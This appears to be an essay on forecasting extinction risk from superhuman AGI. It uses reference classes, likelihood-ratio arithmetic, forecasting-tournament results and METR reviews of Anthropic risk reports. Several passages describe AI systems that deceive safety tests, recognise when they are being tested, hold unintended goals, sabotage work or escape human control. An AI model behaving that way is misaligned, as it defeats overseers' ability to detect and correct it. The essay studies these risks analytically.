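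Their objection is stronger against some uses of reference classes than others. Freitas-Groff assumes that superhuman AGI exists, so he doesn't need a class that predicts whether anyone will build it, and the last-survivor factor may be partly the same for AGI as for other causes. But they are right that asteroids and pandemics provide almost no evidence about whether people will lose control of AI, which is the source of most of the uncertainty.

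Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing government policy on these forecasts, but not to making them as academic research. They think a government that imposes costly restrictions owes the public a better justification than a forecaster's guess. That is reasonable, but a government that does nothing is also relying on a guess about the risk.

They also make their own comparisons. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) likens AI to electricity and the internet, and criticises the tendency to treat it as "akin to a separate species". The paper doesn't calculate a probability from these comparisons, but it puts AI among technologies that transformed society without destroying it, and rejects the class Freitas-Groff weights most heavily.

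They now take rapid progress more seriously than that comparison might suggest. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, and treat the possibility that AI will automate AI research as something to measure. They still think that people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology, and that this will limit how fast AI transforms society. They want society to become more resilient to AI's dangers rather than rely only on making the models safe.

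Kapoor and colleagues plan to test AI agents regularly on long, open-ended tasks, including research. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Unlike counts of extinct mammals, such results can help show whether AI is becoming the kind of independent competitor that the species comparison assumes.

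## How far evidence about AI should move the starting figure

The known threats suggest a 0.0054% risk of extinction in the first fifty years of superhuman AGI, which is odds of about 1 to 18,500. Some AI researchers put the risk above 10%. Evidence about AI could in principle justify that, but it would have to be very strong. Dividing the final odds by the starting odds gives the likelihood ratio it would need. A final risk of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, so the ratio is

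(1/99) ÷ (1/18,500) ≈ 190

To raise the starting figure to 1%, the evidence as a whole would have to be about 190 times as probable if AGI will cause extinction as if it won't. Raising it to 10% would take a ratio of about 2,060. The table gives the ratios for other starting figures.

| Starting figure | To reach 1% | To reach 10% | To reach 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known threats, over fifty years (0.0054%) | 190 | 2,060 | 18,500 |
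| Man-made threats only, over fifty years (0.014%) | 72 | 790 | 7,100 |
| Known threats, per event (0.122%) | 8 | 91 | 820 |
| Average of Freitas-Groff's classes (3.75%) | 0.26 | 2.9 | 26 |
| Newly capable species (6.7%) | 0.14 | 1.5 | 14 |

A ratio below 1 means the evidence points toward safety. Someone who starts from the average of all the classes needs evidence of safety to get down to 1%, while someone who starts from the figure for asteroids and pandemics needs a great deal of evidence of danger to get up to it.

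Eleven independent findings, each twice as probable if AGI will cause extinction as if it won't, would give a likelihood ratio of 2,048. But that many independent findings are hard to find, and some obvious candidates, such as the existence of persuasive arguments that AGI is dangerous, add little. Freitas-Groff chose the known threats partly because people have made persuasive arguments about them too, so the arguments about AGI can raise the figure only to the extent that they are better than the arguments about threats such as supervolcanoes.

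Rapid progress in AI should raise the starting figure only if it makes AGI more dangerous, for example by leaving less time to make it safe. The figure already assumes that somebody builds superhuman AGI. News that AGI may arrive soon therefore raises the chance of extinction in the next decade, but not necessarily the chance of extinction if AGI is built.

### Arguments that share a premise

Likelihood ratios multiply only when each one takes the earlier evidence into account. For two pieces of evidence, A and B, the combined ratio is

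(ratio for A) × (ratio for B, given that A is already known)

If B was bound to follow from A, the second ratio is 1, and B adds nothing.

Many arguments about AGI depend on the same premise, for instance that training gives advanced AI systems lasting goals their developers didn't intend. Suppose this premise is true in every world where AGI causes extinction and in 20% of the worlds where it doesn't. Researchers run tests that come out positive 80% of the time if the premise is true and 20% of the time if it is false. The chance of a positive result is then 80% in the extinction worlds. In the others it is

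0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

so one positive test has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.32, or 2.5. The next table compares the result of multiplying 2.5 by itself for each further test with the correct ratio.

| Positive tests | Ratio if multiplied as independent | Correct ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 9,500 | 5.0 |

Ten positive tests raise the risk from 0.0054% to 0.027%, not to 34% as it may appear. The tests are evidence only about whether the premise is true, and even certainty that it is true would multiply the odds of extinction by only five.

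Raising the probability further requires evidence on a different question, such as whether people could contain a system with unintended goals, or whether it would have any reason to pursue the last survivors. Three unrelated premises with the same ceiling of 5 would give a combined ratio of at most 125, which would raise a probability of 0.0054% to 0.67%. A premise can raise the probability much more if it is almost never true in worlds where humans survive, but anyone who claims this has to explain how they know.

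The same mistake is possible with reassuring evidence. If a deceptive model could pass several safety tests in the same way, passing all of them is not much stronger evidence of safety than passing one.

### Evidence that changes the class

Evidence can also change the estimate by showing that AGI belongs in a different reference class. The forecaster who gives a 95% chance that AGI is like the known threats and a 5% chance that it is like a newly capable species has an estimate of 0.34% before she looks at any AI system.

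Suppose she then learns that AI agents can run a business for a year without help, and judges this five times as probable if AGI will be an independent competitor to humans. The odds for the species class rise from 1 to 19 to 5 to 19, or about 21%, and her estimate becomes

0.21 × 6.7% + 0.79 × 0.0054% ≈ 1.4%

A ratio of five has raised her estimate past 1%, whereas she would have needed a ratio of 190 if she had been certain about the class. This seems a more realistic account of how people end up far above the known-threats figure. They mostly doubt that asteroids and pandemics are the right comparison, and with that doubt, even modest evidence can raise their estimate a lot. But evidence about which class is right can't raise her estimate above 6.7%, because that is the most the species class gives. Going higher requires evidence that AGI is more dangerous than a typical newcomer in that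 class.

### How much of the case is still intuitive

In 2023, Freitas-Groff thought that the case for AGI risk consisted largely of intuitive arguments. Researchers have since collected much more evidence about how AI systems behave. For example, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cybersecurity tests in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Companies also publish detailed arguments about the danger from their own models, and outsiders review these arguments.

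Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one of these arguments. One of its main claims is that severe misalignment (a model having aims its developers didn't intend) is very unlikely to be both pervasive in the company's models and unknown to the company. It supports this with four narrower claims, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, how the company trained its current models, and tests of those models. None of the four is stronger than "unlikely", so the conclusion of "very unlikely" depends on combining them.

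The good record of earlier models and the results for current ones are probably not independent evidence. Both rely partly on tests to reveal any misalignment, so if models can tell when they are being tested, both could be wrong for the same reason. Anthropic lists this among its report's limitations, saying that such awareness may be more common than it believes.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods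 would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

For an estimate of AGI risk, the reason the models posed little risk matters more than the finding that they did. If they had been safe because training reliably gave them good aims, we would have some reason to expect the same of their successors. Limited capability gives no such reassurance, because superhuman AGI won't be limited in that way. Weak models would be unable to cause a catastrophe whether or not later models were going to cause one, so the finding has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

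The quality of the tests matters in the same way. Suppose a well-aligned model passes an assessment 95% of the time. If a badly misaligned model would also pass 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio for a pass is 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, so a pass lowers the odds of misalignment by only about a sixth. If the misaligned model would pass just 10% of the time, a pass would divide those odds by more than nine. METR's doubts suggest that current assessments are closer to the first case.

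A year earlier, METR (2025) had also relied partly on limited capability when it agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. It thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's evaluations wouldn't make obvious, but considered this unlikely, partly because of experience with previous models and partly because Opus 4 could do so little.

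This reason for confidence is getting weaker. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. The tests couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, but METR thought it was probably still unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

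METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI is helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports the estimate.

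The case for AGI risk rests less on intuition than it did, but only parts of it have gained evidence. Researchers have now seen AI systems pursue a task at other people's expense and speed up the development of their successors. Nobody has seen a system permanently escape human control or try to kill scattered survivors. The behaviour seen so far is what one would expect if AGI will be dangerous, but it is also fairly likely if developers will notice such problems and fix them in time. A combined likelihood ratio of between 2 and 10 seems defensible, though no one has a precise way to calculate it. That would raise the known-threats figure to between 0.01% and 0.05%, and the average across classes from 3.75% to between 7% and 28%. The choice of starting figure still affects the result far more than the evidence does.

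### What forecasters said in 2022

Researchers can also ask forecasters for a final answer and let them choose their own starting point and evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams, explained their reasoning and tried to persuade each other. Because forecasts about 2100 can't be scored for decades, the organisers paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accurately predicting what other participants would forecast.

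The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the overall results, and the discussion below it gives some of the figures for separate causes. All figures here are medians for the period to 2100.

| Cause of extinction | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any cause | 1% | 6% |
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | – |

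Even the superforecasters' estimate for AI is about seventy times the known-threats figure, although it allows for the chance that nobody builds AGI. Answering a separate question, they put the risk of extinction from AI at about 0.2%, rising to 1% if AGI or something similarly transformative arrived by 2070. The 1% is the better comparison, since Freitas-Groff's figures also assume that AGI exists. A forecaster starting from the known threats would need the ratio of 190 to reach 1%.

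They rated AI very differently from an average member of the known-threats class. They gave nuclear war a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, and AI a 2.1% chance, but they thought AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. Dividing the extinction estimates by the catastrophe estimates gives a last-survivor factor of roughly 18% for AI and 2% for nuclear war. These factors are rough because the medians of different questions aren't necessarily consistent with each other. The forecasts suggest that they accepted the argument that an AI catastrophe would be harder to survive, although some of them objected that an AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places.

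Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for biological risks and nuclear war. They may have disagreed about something the causes share, such as how hard it is to kill everyone, or some may find the world more dangerous than others do. The correlation fits both explanations, and under either one, a forecaster's estimate for AI partly reflects beliefs that aren't about AI. Those beliefs can't explain the whole disagreement, because the two groups' estimates differed most, in percentage points, for AI and least for nuclear war.

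*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side of a forecasting tournament materially moved the other in four months of discussion, despite the incentives. Different priors alone wouldn't explain this. If one person starts at 0.0054% and another at 3.75%, and both accept an argument with a likelihood ratio of 10, they move to 0.054% and 28%. They still disagree, but both have moved a lot. The tournament's participants must have already known the arguments, not thought them strong, or not engaged with them.

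Some evidence supports the last of these. Several participants complained afterwards that written comments were a poor way to discuss such a complicated subject, and that replies could take more than a week. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

The organisers also found that the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. If both groups expect the same next few years, whatever happens will be about equally probable on either view. Its likelihood ratio will be close to 1, so it will do little to settle the argument.

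The experts' figures call for some caution. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The background material on AI also listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%, and this may have pulled people towards similar numbers.

The wording of a question can greatly change people's estimates of low probabilities. When the organisers surveyed the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% with one version of the question and 1 in 15 million with another, which asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples. One of the Institute's staff thought the tournament's participants were probably less affected by wording, because the experts had already formed views and the superforecasters were used to probabilities, but nobody had tested this.

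### How accurate the forecasters have been

By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Those about AI included three on its scores in MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams) and QuALITY (reading long passages). A fourth was about gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

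| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The four results together probably favour the experts' view of AI progress by far less than the 65 to 1 that comes from multiplying the last column, because this is another case of a shared premise. All four depended heavily on how fast AI was improving in general, so once someone knew that models had done surprisingly well on MATH, their success on MMLU was much less surprising.

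The experts weren't better forecasters overall. Across all scored questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The experts seem to have expected faster change in general, which helped them on AI and hurt them on climate technology. They predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

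Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen. A rule that always predicts no change would be right about human extinction every year until extinction happened, so success on such questions is weak evidence of whether a forecaster's estimate of AGI risk is too low.

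The people who were most accurate on the scored short-run questions weren't noticeably more or less worried about long-run risks than the others, and the correlations were all close to zero. At least for now, the dispute can't be settled by siding with the more accurate forecasters, though this doesn't show that both sides are equally right.

Superforecasters underestimated AI progress, and AGI now looks likely to arrive sooner than most of them expected, which gives them a reason to raise their overall estimate of the risk from AI. But they put the risk at about 1% even if AGI arrives by 2070, so certainty that it will arrive by then would not raise their estimate much above 1%. To raise it further, they would have to conclude that AGI is more dangerous than they thought, and scores on mathematics and reading tests are weak evidence of that.

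Forecasters sometimes overestimate AI progress too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that some people had expected scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, to end 2025 near 90%, but the scores ended the year at around 80%. That error was much smaller than the one on the Olympiad, but it's a reason not to add a fixed correction to every forecast.

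### Estimates in 2026

The tournament closed a month before ChatGPT's release, so its figures are old. More recent estimates come mostly from individuals, and some are much higher.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, while judging current models to be low-risk. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) covers the debate in which he made both judgments. They are compatible because he expects the danger to come from systems more capable than today's. METR's verdict is only mildly reassuring for the same reason.

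His estimate is even further from the figure for the known threats than the first table suggests, because it covers ten years instead of fifty. Over ten years, the known threats imply a risk of about 0.001%, and raising that to 10% requires a likelihood ratio of about 10,000. It's hard to see how evidence about today's models could be that strong. But starting from the 3.75% average across Freitas-Groff's classes, reaching 10% requires a ratio of only about 3. The estimate is therefore easier to defend for someone who thinks that a more capable species is the better comparison and that the danger would come soon after AGI arrives.

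The sceptical end of the range is harder to update because the tournament has had no later round. Superforecasters who still hold their 2022 view would put the risk at about 1% if AGI is built. Other forecasters with good records are more worried. In the discussion of the tournament, one commenter pointed out that the forecasting group Samotsvety and the prediction platform Metaculus, which had both done very well in an annual forecasting contest, gave higher estimates for AI catastrophe than the average superforecaster. He admitted that the sample was tiny and that he might have noticed the pattern because he agreed with them.

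Freitas-Groff's final estimates for both extinction and takeover were above his priors, though he gave no exact figures. Collecting the reference classes had lowered his estimate of extinction and raised his estimate of how much AI would matter. His rough guess was that AI would erode human autonomy over about 10% of our future.
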